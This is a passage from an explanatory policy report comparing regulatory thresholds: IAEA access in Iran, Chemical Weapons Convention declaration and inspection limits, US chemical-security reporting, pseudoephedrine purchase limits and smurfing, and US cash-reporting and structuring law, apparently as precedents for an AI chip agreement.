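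By November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites, and a second war, begun on 28 February 2026, had brought further strikes. The only plant inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. In September its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) says that the IAEA did not know its precise location.

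The missing information does not show that Iran is rebuilding. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But the location of the highly enriched uranium was still unknown.

The remaining obstacle to inspections is mainly political. In a joint statement, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was "no current technical reason" for inspectors to stay away (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). A few days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's demands.

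## How do rules on chemical precursors use several thresholds at once?

Unlike the Iran agreement, which covered one government and a handful of plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers 193 states and thousands of factories. Many of these factories are ordinary businesses that make plastics, pesticides or medicines. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. For most chemicals on the second and third lists, a site that exceeds a lower threshold must declare its activity, and inspectors may visit if it exceeds a higher one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, collects the declarations and sends the inspectors.

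### Why one number was not enough

The lists reflect how useful a chemical is to industry as well as how dangerous it is. In the OPCW's published text of the Convention, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, mustard gas, ricin and a few precursors one step away from a nerve agent. Schedule 2 covers other toxic chemicals and important precursors that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

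According to OPCW (2025), states shipped one another about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023. A threshold low enough to be useful for Schedule 2 would cover nearly every user of Schedule 3 chemicals.

One threshold for each chemical would not have been enough, because an inspection takes much more work than a declaration, which is a form. Inspecting a Schedule 2 site took an average of 18 inspector days in 2024. With two thresholds, the OPCW can know about many sites and spend its inspectors' time on the larger ones.

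| Chemical | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

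India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, describes the inspection threshold as generally ten times the declaration threshold. The last two rows cover plants that make none of the listed chemicals. According to UK government (2016) guidance, these plants are included because they are versatile enough to make other chemicals. Sites that produce only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

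A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time. It also may not acquire more than 1 tonne in any year, so it cannot repeatedly use up and refill its stock. It may use these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

Most production must take place at a single small facility, where the Convention also limits the equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. A few other approved facilities may make up to 10 kg a year each. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it, but this exemption does not cover work on protection.

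### What the thresholds count

The Schedule 2 and 3 thresholds measure a year's activity at a plant site, which the Convention defines as a local group of plants under one operational control. The Schedule 2 thresholds cover production, processing and consumption, while the Schedule 3 threshold covers only production. A warehouse could therefore store thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical without requiring a site declaration.

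A trace of a listed chemical in a factory's product poses little risk, but exempting all mixtures would let someone hide a large quantity by diluting it. The Convention therefore has a separate rule for low concentrations, which exempts them unless the chemical would be easy to recover and its total weight would pose a risk. It left the member states to set the percentages later.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in 2000 that mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor need no declaration. They did not agree on a rule for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009. Under that rule, a mixture containing 1 percent or less is exempt, and one containing between 1 and 10 percent is exempt only if the year's total of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold.

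### One plant through the tiers

A factory that used 800 kg of a Schedule 2 precursor to make ink in 2021 would make no declaration, because the threshold is 1 tonne. Its government would still have to report national totals for the chemical, and the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) applies no minimum quantity when compiling them.

The factory plans to use 4 tonnes in 2022. Its government must tell the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and report the actual amount within 90 days after it ends. The declaration gives the plant's owner, address and capacity, and the purpose of the work. The factory is still not subject to routine inspections.

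In 2023 orders rise and the factory uses 12 tonnes, so it becomes subject to inspection. The first inspection should take place within a year. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the team may stay for up to 96 hours. Inspectors check that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that its records match its declaration and that nobody has diverted any of the precursor. They may look at delivery areas, pipes and waste equipment, and take samples.

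Business then collapses, and the factory uses 500 kg in 2024. It remains subject to declaration and inspection until the end of 2026, because both thresholds apply to the previous three calendar years as well as the year ahead.

If the same factory began making 150 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, it would have to declare that too. At 250 tonnes, it would enter a pool of sites from which a computer program picks at random for inspection. Inspectors would give 120 hours' notice and stay no more than 24 hours.

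The rules are weaker against a company that splits its work among sites. Ten sites that each use 900 kg of the precursor would consume 9 tonnes in total, but none would have to declare. The wording for Schedule 3 seems to apply the 30-tonne threshold to each plant within a site, so eight plants making 25 tonnes each might not have to declare either. National totals would show that the chemical was being used in the country, but not where. The draft AI agreement goes further by adding together chips at separate sites if their owners network them.

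### How many sites get a visit

At the end of 2024 the OPCW counted 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 5,072 were large enough to inspect. Inspectors made 200 visits that year:

| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

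At that pace, a Schedule 2 site would be inspected on average about once every five or six years, and a site making unlisted chemicals about once every 32 years. If all sites making unlisted chemicals were equally likely to be selected, nearly three in four would go ten years without an inspection.

The Convention also limits how many inspections a country receives each year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, the maximum is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country reaches 20 when it has 340 sites, so one with 1,000 would have at most 2 percent of them inspected in a year.

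In 2024, inspectors had no doubts about compliance serious enough to record as "uncertainties," but they found many faults in the paperwork. After 108 of the 200 inspections, they recommended adding information to the declaration, and three sites turned out to be too small to inspect. Of the 102 states that declared their past activities, 76 did so on time.

When one member state ships a chemical to another, both report the transfer, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. For 2023, the two sides' reports did not match in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, or 70 percent. Some mismatches must have innocent causes, such as a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January. But a diverted shipment would look much the same on paper, and investigators would have to find it among hundreds of other mismatches.

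The OPCW also makes fewer industry inspections than it did from 2015 to 2019, when it made 241 a year. The total fell to about 80 during the Covid-19 pandemic and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) objects to a plan for just 210 in 2026 and calls for 241 in 2027, which it describes as a return to normal practice. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports restoring the old number.

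The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives a figure of 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and warns that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries could prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 programme.

### Small, unlisted and undeclared production

A threshold in tonnes works best when the dangerous chemicals are about equally potent. But potency varies widely, so a small plant making a very potent drug ingredient may matter more than a large one making solvents. In 2024 member states held consultations on highly active pharmaceutical ingredients and on chemicals made using biological processes. The second topic is difficult because the thresholds for unlisted chemicals apply to production "by synthesis", and it is debatable whether that includes fermentation.

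The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny is an extreme case. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had found epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that laboratories have been able to make since the 1990s, in samples from his body. The OPCW's Director-General told member states that it is more toxic than VX, one of the nerve agents in Schedule 1. Epibatidine is not on any schedule, and no threshold measured in tonnes could cover the amount needed to kill one person.

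The use was still illegal. The Director-General pointed out that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon under the Convention when someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity. The schedules only determine which chemicals a site must declare and which ones inspectors routinely check. Like the IAEA's 8 kg, the thresholds do not permit anyone to make a weapon from a smaller amount.

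Member states can update the lists without renegotiating the treaty. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects, the deadlines add up to about 14 months from proposal to entry into force. An objection sends the decision to the full conference of member states. Member states added several groups of nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, after the poisonings in the English city of Salisbury. Amending the main treaty is much harder, because a single negative vote blocks an amendment and, if it passes, every state that voted in favour must ratify it.

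A government that lies in its declarations is a more serious problem than a badly placed threshold. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. OPCW staff identified 26 issues with its declaration, and only 7 had been resolved by March 2026. The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 gave the OPCW far better access, and its staff have since heard of more than 100 places that may have been involved in the programme.

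A member state with such suspicions can request a challenge inspection under the Convention, including at undeclared sites. No state requested one in 2024.

### The American programme: reports by the holder

The United States built a second system for its own chemical plants, this time to protect them from terrorists. Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules the next year. The department listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and gave each a screening threshold quantity. A facility that held at least the threshold quantity of any listed chemical had 60 days to fill in an online questionnaire.

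These quantities applied to what a facility held, which makes the programme a closer precedent for a register of AI chips than the Convention's yearly totals. The same chemical could also have more than one threshold, depending on the danger. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds for the risk of release on site and 500 pounds for the risk of theft, since a thief can take a small quantity to a crowded place.

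The department used the questionnaire answers to decide whether a facility was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. A high-risk facility had to write a security plan and accept inspections. More than 40,000 facilities reported over the life of the programme, and about 3,200 were in the high-risk tiers at its end. The small initial reports therefore let officials concentrate on fewer than one site in ten.

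But the ranking depended on facilities answering accurately. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 44 percent of facilities with a toxic release threat had misreported how far a release could do harm. The department had used that distance, without verifying it, to help decide which facilities were high-risk.

### West, Texas

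On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in West, Texas, caused an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260 others. The company stored ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode in a fire. It had told a Texas state agency that it had as much as 270 tons on site, apparently about 270 times the federal screening quantity of 2,000 pounds, but it had never sent the Department of Homeland Security the questionnaire.

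The department had no reason to notice West's failure to report, because facilities that held no chemicals of interest did not have to report either. British practice under the Convention avoids some of this ambiguity. Under UK government (2025) guidance, a site that expects no declarable activity should state categorically that it will not make Schedule 3 chemicals above the threshold. Officials can then follow up with sites that fail to answer, although only if they already know about them.

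It is less clear that a report would have saved anyone. The programme dealt with theft and attack, whereas the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found fault with how the fertiliser was stored, in a combustible building without sprinklers. The cause of the fire is also disputed. Federal arson investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had set it deliberately, but the Board never established a cause. So although the case is good evidence that a large holder can go unnoticed for years, we can infer little from it about what the authorities would have prevented if they had known.

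Another government had the information in its files. After the explosion, the department began comparing its list with state and federal records to find other facilities that had not reported. GAO found in 2014 that 1,345 facilities had reported ammonium nitrate to the programme, but that no agency knew how many facilities held it nationwide. Exemptions and gaps in each agency's data made a full count impossible.

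Self-reporting also depends on a law that requires it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the legal authority expired on 28 July. The department could no longer require reports, inspect security plans or check the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals against the terrorist watchlist, though it could still advise facilities on request. Two years later Congress had not restored the programme, and the records officials had collected since 2007 were going out of date.

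## Why did purchase limits on cold medicine not stop small methamphetamine labs?

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets thresholds for factories, mostly in tonnes, while the American limits on pseudoephedrine apply to individual shoppers, in grams. People who make methamphetamine from this decongestant can buy it at a pharmacy, so the limits also have to apply to millions of customers who simply have a cold.

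Congress set the present limits in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006. The number of labs that police found fell sharply, then more than doubled within three years. By then many lab operators were recruiting other people to buy the medicine, each within the limit.

### What the 2005 Act requires

A shop may sell one person at most 3.6 g of pseudoephedrine a day, however many purchases that person makes, and a person may buy at most 9 g in 30 days. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) gives the daily limit as 146 ordinary 30 mg tablets and the 30-day limit as 366.

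These limits allow more than a daily user needs. A buyer may purchase 48 of the strongest tablets in the DEA's conversion table, which contain 240 mg each, in 30 days, while someone who took one every day would need only 30. A person who isn't ill has the same allowance and can sell everything they buy.

The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products*, require shops to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer must show photo identification and sign a logbook, which records their name and address, the product, the quantity and the time. The shop must keep each entry for at least two years. The only sale that doesn't have to be logged is a single package of 60 mg or less.

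An ordinary shop is responsible only for the daily limit. The 30-day limit applies to the buyer, who commits an offence by knowingly exceeding it, according to DEA's *CMEA General Information*. Mail-order sellers and mobile vendors also have their own 30-day limit of 7.5 g per customer. Making buyers responsible for the 30-day limit at ordinary shops made sense in 2006, because a pharmacist with a paper logbook could not know what a customer had bought at other shops. But it meant that shop staff could not enforce that limit against someone who visited several shops.

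### What each earlier rule left open

Congress had been adjusting these controls since 1988, and each version left drug makers another source:

| Law | What it controlled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk sales of precursor chemicals | Finished medicines, including tablets |
| 1993 | Medicines with ephedrine, a close relative of pseudoephedrine, as the only active ingredient | Pseudoephedrine tablets and ephedrine mixed with other drugs |
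| 1996 | Large sales of those products too | Ordinary retail packs, mainly blister packs |
| 2000 | Sales above 9 g of pseudoephedrine in one transaction | Blister packs, still |
| 2005 | Total purchases by each person | Purchases by different people |

Methamphetamine makers moved from bulk powder to ephedrine tablets, and then to pseudoephedrine. The 1996 law covered pseudoephedrine, but retailers' sales of ordinary over-the-counter packs did not count as regulated transactions (Federal Register, 2002). These packs could each contain up to 3 g of the drug.

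For non-exempt products, the 1996 and 2000 laws allowed a shop to sell more than the threshold if it registered with the DEA and kept records. Hardly any shop wanted the paperwork, and by 2006 only two sellers in the country had registered as retail distributors. The DEA concluded that the record-keeping threshold had worked in practice much like a sales limit. But much of the medicine came in blister packs, which were exempt from the threshold.

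The 2005 Act ended that exemption. The 2000 law had limited each transaction, so a customer could buy 9 g, pay, and start another. The 2005 Act applied its limits to everything one person bought in a day or in 30 days, but it did not add together the purchases of people acting as a group.

### The fall and the rebound

GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) is the most detailed official study. GAO analysed nearly 149,000 lab incidents that police reported to the DEA from 2002 to 2011 and interviewed officials in six states. An incident may be a working lab, a dump site, or a discovery of chemicals or glassware.

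| Lab incidents | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,155 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |
| Oklahoma (electronic log from 2006) | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee (electronic log from 2006) | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky (electronic log from 2008) | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oregon (prescription only from July 2006) | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington (no prescription rule) | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
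| Mississippi (prescription only from July 2010) | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 |

The national total fell by 71 percent in three years. Officials attributed most of the drop to the restrictions on sales, but the federal Act can account for only part of it. States began adopting their own limits in 2004, and the total had fallen to 17,866 in 2005, before any federal purchase limit took effect.

From 2007 to 2010 the total more than doubled, but it was still 37 percent below the peak. The 2011 figure is probably too low. Police had to report an incident only if the DEA paid for the clean-up, and the DEA had no money for clean-ups from February to September of that year.

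Officials blamed the rebound partly on a new way of making very small batches, which needed less pseudoephedrine. Among labs whose capacity was given in reports from 2008 to 2011, 87 percent could make less than 2 ounces (56 g) at a time. A limit per person hinders a lab less when the lab needs less pseudoephedrine. Better training algorithms would weaken a chip limit in the same way.

The other development was smurfing, in which many people make small purchases that someone later combines.

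### How smurfing worked

Some smurfing groups were a drug user with a few relatives or friends. Others were run as businesses, with organisers who recruited buyers, including students, elderly people and homeless people, and sold the boxes of cold medicine to brokers. Some brokers supplied Mexican trafficking organisations that ran very large labs in California. GAO found that boxes costing $7 or less could sell for between $30 and $100.

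The average box sold in 2011 through the main electronic log contained about 2 g, so one person could buy four a month within the limit. At GAO's prices, those four boxes would bring a profit of roughly $90 to $370. The limit capped each buyer's income from smurfing, but an organiser who wanted more medicine could find more buyers.

Police could not arrest someone merely for buying 9 g of pseudoephedrine a month. Buying it for a drug maker is a crime if the buyer knows its purpose or has good reason to suspect it, but prosecutors have to prove that. By contrast, deliberately splitting a cash transaction to avoid a bank report is an offence in itself. Officers told GAO that smurfing rings took a lot of time to investigate because so many people were involved.

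### What the electronic log could block

The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) solved the problem of separate paper logbooks by combining sales records in a shared database. When a customer presents identification, the shop sends the details of the sale to the database, which adds up that person's purchases across all participating shops and states. If the sale would exceed a limit, the clerk receives an alert to refuse it. Clerks can override the alert, for example if a customer threatens them.

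Pseudoephedrine manufacturers pay for the system, so states get it free. Seventeen states were using it by the end of 2012, and 29 had laws on the system by early 2014.

In 2011 the log covered 11 states and recorded about 15.5 million purchases. It blocked another 435,406, about one for every 36 that went through. The blocked purchases contained 1.1 tonnes of pseudoephedrine, against 31 tonnes sold. Some of the blocked customers had not exceeded a purchase limit, because the system also blocks people who are too young or, in some states, have a conviction for making methamphetamine.

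These figures show that NPLEx enforced the rule as Congress wrote it, but not how much pseudoephedrine it kept from labs. A refused customer could send a relative to buy the medicine, and GAO had no data on what refused customers did next.

Between 2007 and 2010, lab incidents rose 2.2-fold nationally, but 3.6-fold in Tennessee, 4.4-fold in Kentucky and 7.7-fold in Oklahoma, the three states that had used electronic tracking longest. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from tracking, but they do not show that it made matters worse. States with a growing problem had more reason to adopt tracking, and incidents might have risen further without it.

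In 2012 a routine traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy 664 g. The system had blocked only one of their purchases, of 2.4 g. Eight people buying 9 g a month in their own names could have acquired 648 g over the same period without exceeding any limit. The false names would therefore have gained the ring very little extra medicine, and were presumably meant mainly to keep the same eight people from appearing in the log month after month.

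Blocking sales also had an unexpected drawback for investigators. Tennessee and Indiana had previously used databases that recorded illegal sales without stopping them, and officers could use a recorded violation to get a warrant to search the buyer's home. Once NPLEx blocked such sales, buyers no longer created that evidence, and officers in both states told GAO that investigations took longer. Other officers still found the log useful, especially for proving a case after they had found a lab. But false identities made the log less useful as evidence, and prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitness evidence of the purchases before they would file charges.

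### Requiring a prescription

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 replaced the allowance with a prescription requirement for every buyer, as did 63 cities and counties in Missouri. This rule removes the unneeded allowances that smurfs used, so each additional buyer has to persuade a doctor to write a prescription.

In both states the number of lab incidents fell, and local officials credited the rule. Oregon's total had already dropped by 63 percent before the rule began, so GAO tried to separate the effect from the wider trend. It compared Oregon's change with the change in states that had no such rule:

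effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

GAO estimated that the prescription rule had cut Oregon's rate of lab seizures per 100,000 people by more than 90 percent. It adjusted for factors such as region, the make-up of the population, police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of that estimate. Incidents fell by 95 percent in Oregon between 2005 and 2011, but they also fell by 94 percent in neighbouring Washington, where people could buy the medicine without a prescription. GAO cites two 2012 studies, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Stomberg and Sharma, that did not find the significant drop in Oregon that its own model showed. GAO attributes the disagreement to differences in method and to its use of newer data.

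GAO also compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and again found signs of a drop. It found no similar drops when it ran the same test on Oregon's neighbours. But the mix matched Oregon poorly in the years before the rule, so GAO did not use it to estimate the size of the effect. The evidence supports some reduction in Oregon but does not show how large it was.

Mississippi had too little data for a model. Incidents there fell by 66 percent between 2009 and 2011, but they also fell by more than half in neighbouring Arkansas and Louisiana. The gap in clean-up money discouraged reporting, which may explain part of the drop in all three states. The Missouri evidence is a little better because it compares places within one state. Incidents nearly halved in the south-eastern area where most of the local rules applied, while the state total rose by about 7 percent.

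People could get around these rules by buying the medicine in another state. In less than 11 months, people using Oregon identification bought pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states more than 30,000 times. Over a somewhat longer period, people with Mississippi identification did so more than 172,000 times. Some of these purchases must have been for treating colds, but whenever Oregon police could trace the medicine found at a lab, it had come from another state.

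Arkansas and Alabama responded by restricting sales to out-of-state buyers. From 2011, Arkansas shops could sell cold medicine without a prescription only to people with an Arkansas or active-duty military identity card. Alabama required a prescription from residents of any state that itself required one, so Mississippi residents needed a prescription in Alabama too.

### What it cost people with colds

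The main objection to all these rules, according to a Congressional Research Service report, is that they make it harder for law-abiding people to buy cold medicine. Under the federal limits, most buyers lose a few minutes and some privacy. Pharmacies logged 36 completed purchases for each one that NPLEx stopped, and nearly all the completed purchases required the customer's name and address.

Getting a prescription takes more time and sometimes costs more money, especially for people without insurance. Mississippi pharmacies supplied about 749,000 packages or prescriptions of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 74 percent. Sales of phenylephrine, the decongestant manufacturers offered as a substitute, also fell, by about 4 percent, although many of the missing customers should have switched to it if most of them had been ill.

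One explanation is that much of the pseudoephedrine had been going to labs. But people may also have gone without medicine, bought it in Alabama, or found that phenylephrine did not help, and a recall of several phenylephrine products made the figures harder to interpret. GAO concluded that it could not measure the overall cost to consumers. Few people had complained to the authorities in either state, and many Oregon patients could get a prescription by phone.

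Phenylephrine, the substitute for pseudoephedrine, later turned out to be worse than GAO had been told. In 2007 an advisory committee to the Food and Drug Administration judged it effective at the usual dose, but in 2023 another committee unanimously concluded that it does not work when taken by mouth at that dose. People who gave up pseudoephedrine because it was harder to get therefore lost more than regulators had assumed.

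### Fewer labs, but no shortage of the drug

Closing small labs is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce methamphetamine use. Police reported more than 21,000 children affected by labs between 2002 and 2011, and cleaning up an average site cost between $2,500 and $10,000. But the DEA estimated that Mexican organisations already supplied about 80 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used at the time of GAO's study, so limits on cold medicine could not have had much effect on total supply.

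Dobkin and Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that a 1995 DEA operation that shut down two large precursor suppliers disrupted the methamphetamine market only temporarily. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from about 90 percent to 20 percent, and hospital admissions related to the drug dropped by half. Within four months the price was back to its old level, and within 18 months purity and admissions had nearly recovered. The operation had to target only two suppliers, which is easier than enforcing purchase limits on thousands of buyers.

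*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) compared states that had retail limits with states that had not yet introduced them. The limits reduced the number of labs by about 36 percent, but there was little sign that people used less of the drug. The 36 percent estimate is easier to trust than the national 71 percent fall, which also includes the effects of anything else that changed between 2004 and 2007.

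Production moved to suppliers that did not depend on American pharmacies. La Razón's *Se multiplica 25 veces atención por daños de metanfetamina aquí* (2026), drawing on the United Nations' *World Drug Report 2026*, reports that tighter controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine pushed manufacturers towards other precursors. In North America the shift began around 2008, as production moved from small clandestine labs to industrial ones. Since the 2010s these manufacturers have increasingly used chemicals outside international control, much as American buyers had done on a smaller scale after 1988. Mexican groups remain the main suppliers to the United States, according to Crónica's *ONU alerta que cárteles mexicanos mantienen el control de la producción* (2026).

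Later controls on those other precursors have had a similar result. Cortez (2026), covering the same UN report in *ONU identifica a México como principal origen de la metanfetamina en Norteamérica*, writes that trafficking in them fell between 2020 and 2024. But methamphetamine in the United States stayed near 95 percent pure because manufacturers learned to reuse their chemical waste.

Small American labs have become much rarer. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* put lab seizures at their lowest level in 15 years. It credited the 2005 Act, but also said that domestic producers could not match their competitors on quantity, quality or price. Competition probably explains more of the later decline, because the same limits were in force while lab numbers rose from 2007 to 2010.

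The DEA's main worry is still supply from abroad. Its *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025), as quoted by the West Virginia newspaper The Intelligencer, calls Mexican cartels' trade in fentanyl and methamphetamine "a dire threat to public health". *DEA chief says meth surge 'frightens' him* (Barr and Levine, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the agency also warned of a surge in methamphetamine use.

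The case for requiring a prescription weakened because so few local labs were left. Oregon and Mississippi dropped their prescription rules at the start of 2022 and again let pharmacies sell pseudoephedrine from behind the counter, with identification and purchase limits. New Zealand, which had required a prescription since 2011, let pharmacies sell the medicine without one again in 2024.

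## How does US law deal with cash split to stay below the reporting line?

The federal limit on cold medicine applies to the total each named person buys, so organisers got round it by recruiting more buyers. The cash rules go further by requiring banks to add together transactions made on behalf of the same person, whoever carries the money in. They also make it a crime to split a transaction to avoid a report, a practice lawyers call structuring.

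The reporting duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed because criminals were making more use of banks. The Act set no amount, so the Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972. Banks must still report any cash transaction above that sum. Casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and firms that send money abroad, have the same duty.

The form is a currency transaction report. It gives the name, address and identity number of whoever handled the cash and of anyone they were acting for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Police and other agencies can search FinCEN's database. Filing the report is not an accusation, and the customer can go ahead with the transaction.

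### Which cash a bank must add together

If the line applied to each visit separately, a customer could pay in $9,000 at ten in the morning and another $9,000 at eleven. The Treasury closed that gap in 1987 with an aggregation rule. Under the present text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if three things are true:

- The bank knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person.
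- They fall on the same business day.
- The cash paid in, or the cash taken out, comes to more than $10,000 in total.

All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. If a shop owner deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another that afternoon, neither deposit needs a report alone, but the bank must file one because they total $11,000.

Now suppose she deposits $9,000 on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday. Neither day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank has no duty to report. Whether she has committed a crime depends on why she split the deposit.

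Small changes to these examples give different results:

| One customer's cash | Report due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10,000 in one deposit | No | The total must be more than $10,000 |
| $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | Yes | A weekend deposit counts as Monday's |
| $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at a different bank on the same day | No | Each bank adds up only its own transactions |
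| $6,000 paid in and $5,000 taken out on the same day | No | The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately |
| Two employees each deposit $6,000 for their employer on the same day | Yes | Both act on behalf of the same business |

Every "yes" in the table applies only if the bank knows that the transactions belong together. That is easy to tell when the money goes into one account, but much harder when five strangers working for the same person each buy a money order with cash. The parallel rule for casinos, CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, is more specific about what counts as knowledge, which includes whatever an employee learns on the job, for example by examining the casino's books and logs.

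GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found in interviews with 13 banks and credit unions that they applied the reporting rule in different ways. Some staff took the details of everyone who handed over cash, whatever the amount. Others started at a low figure such as $500, in case the same person came back later in the day. Three large banks asked only when a single transaction exceeded $10,000. A bank that collects fewer details can have less to report, because FinCEN accepts a report without the names of the people who brought the cash if the bank identified none of them, each transaction was below the line and at least one took place at a teller's window.

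Aggregation can also produce reports that are hard to use. One large bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that very large reports sometimes combine unrelated transactions. Agencies still opened 52 percent of the reports with more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports, but this may only be because reports with more names turn up in more searches.

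Shops and other ordinary businesses must also report receiving more than $10,000 in cash. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires them to count two or more "related transactions" together. These can include instalments on different days, so a car dealer may have to add up payments that a bank would treat separately.

### What makes splitting a crime

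Before 1986, the Treasury's rules put the duty to report on the bank, so a customer could split a deposit without breaking any reporting duty of their own. Congress responded with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made it an offence to get round the report.

The offence is now section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. It forbids three things if a person does them "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules:

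1. Causing a bank to fail to file a report that it should have filed.
2. Causing a bank to file a report with an important omission or false statement, for example by giving a false name.
3. Structuring a transaction, or helping someone else to structure one, with one or more banks.

Attempting any of them is also an offence. The third form covers "one or more" institutions, so a person who spreads cash over ten banks commits the offence even though no single bank has anything to report. People who help also commit it, such as someone who deposits cash for a friend so that the bank will not report it, wherever the cash came from.

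Prosecutors must prove that the person structured a transaction, knew banks have to report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. They do not have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal, or that the money came from crime.

Whether the shop owner with two deposits of $9,000 broke the law depends on her purpose. If she took in $9,000 on each day, she did nothing wrong. If she had $18,000 on Tuesday and held back half so that the bank would not file a report, she committed a felony, even though depositing the whole sum at once would only have led the bank to file one.

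Structuring carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years, and the maximum fine doubles, if the person was breaking another federal law at the same time or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The government can also seize the money.

### Ratzlaf and the word "willfully"

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a structurer has to know. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues against its own funds, without a report.

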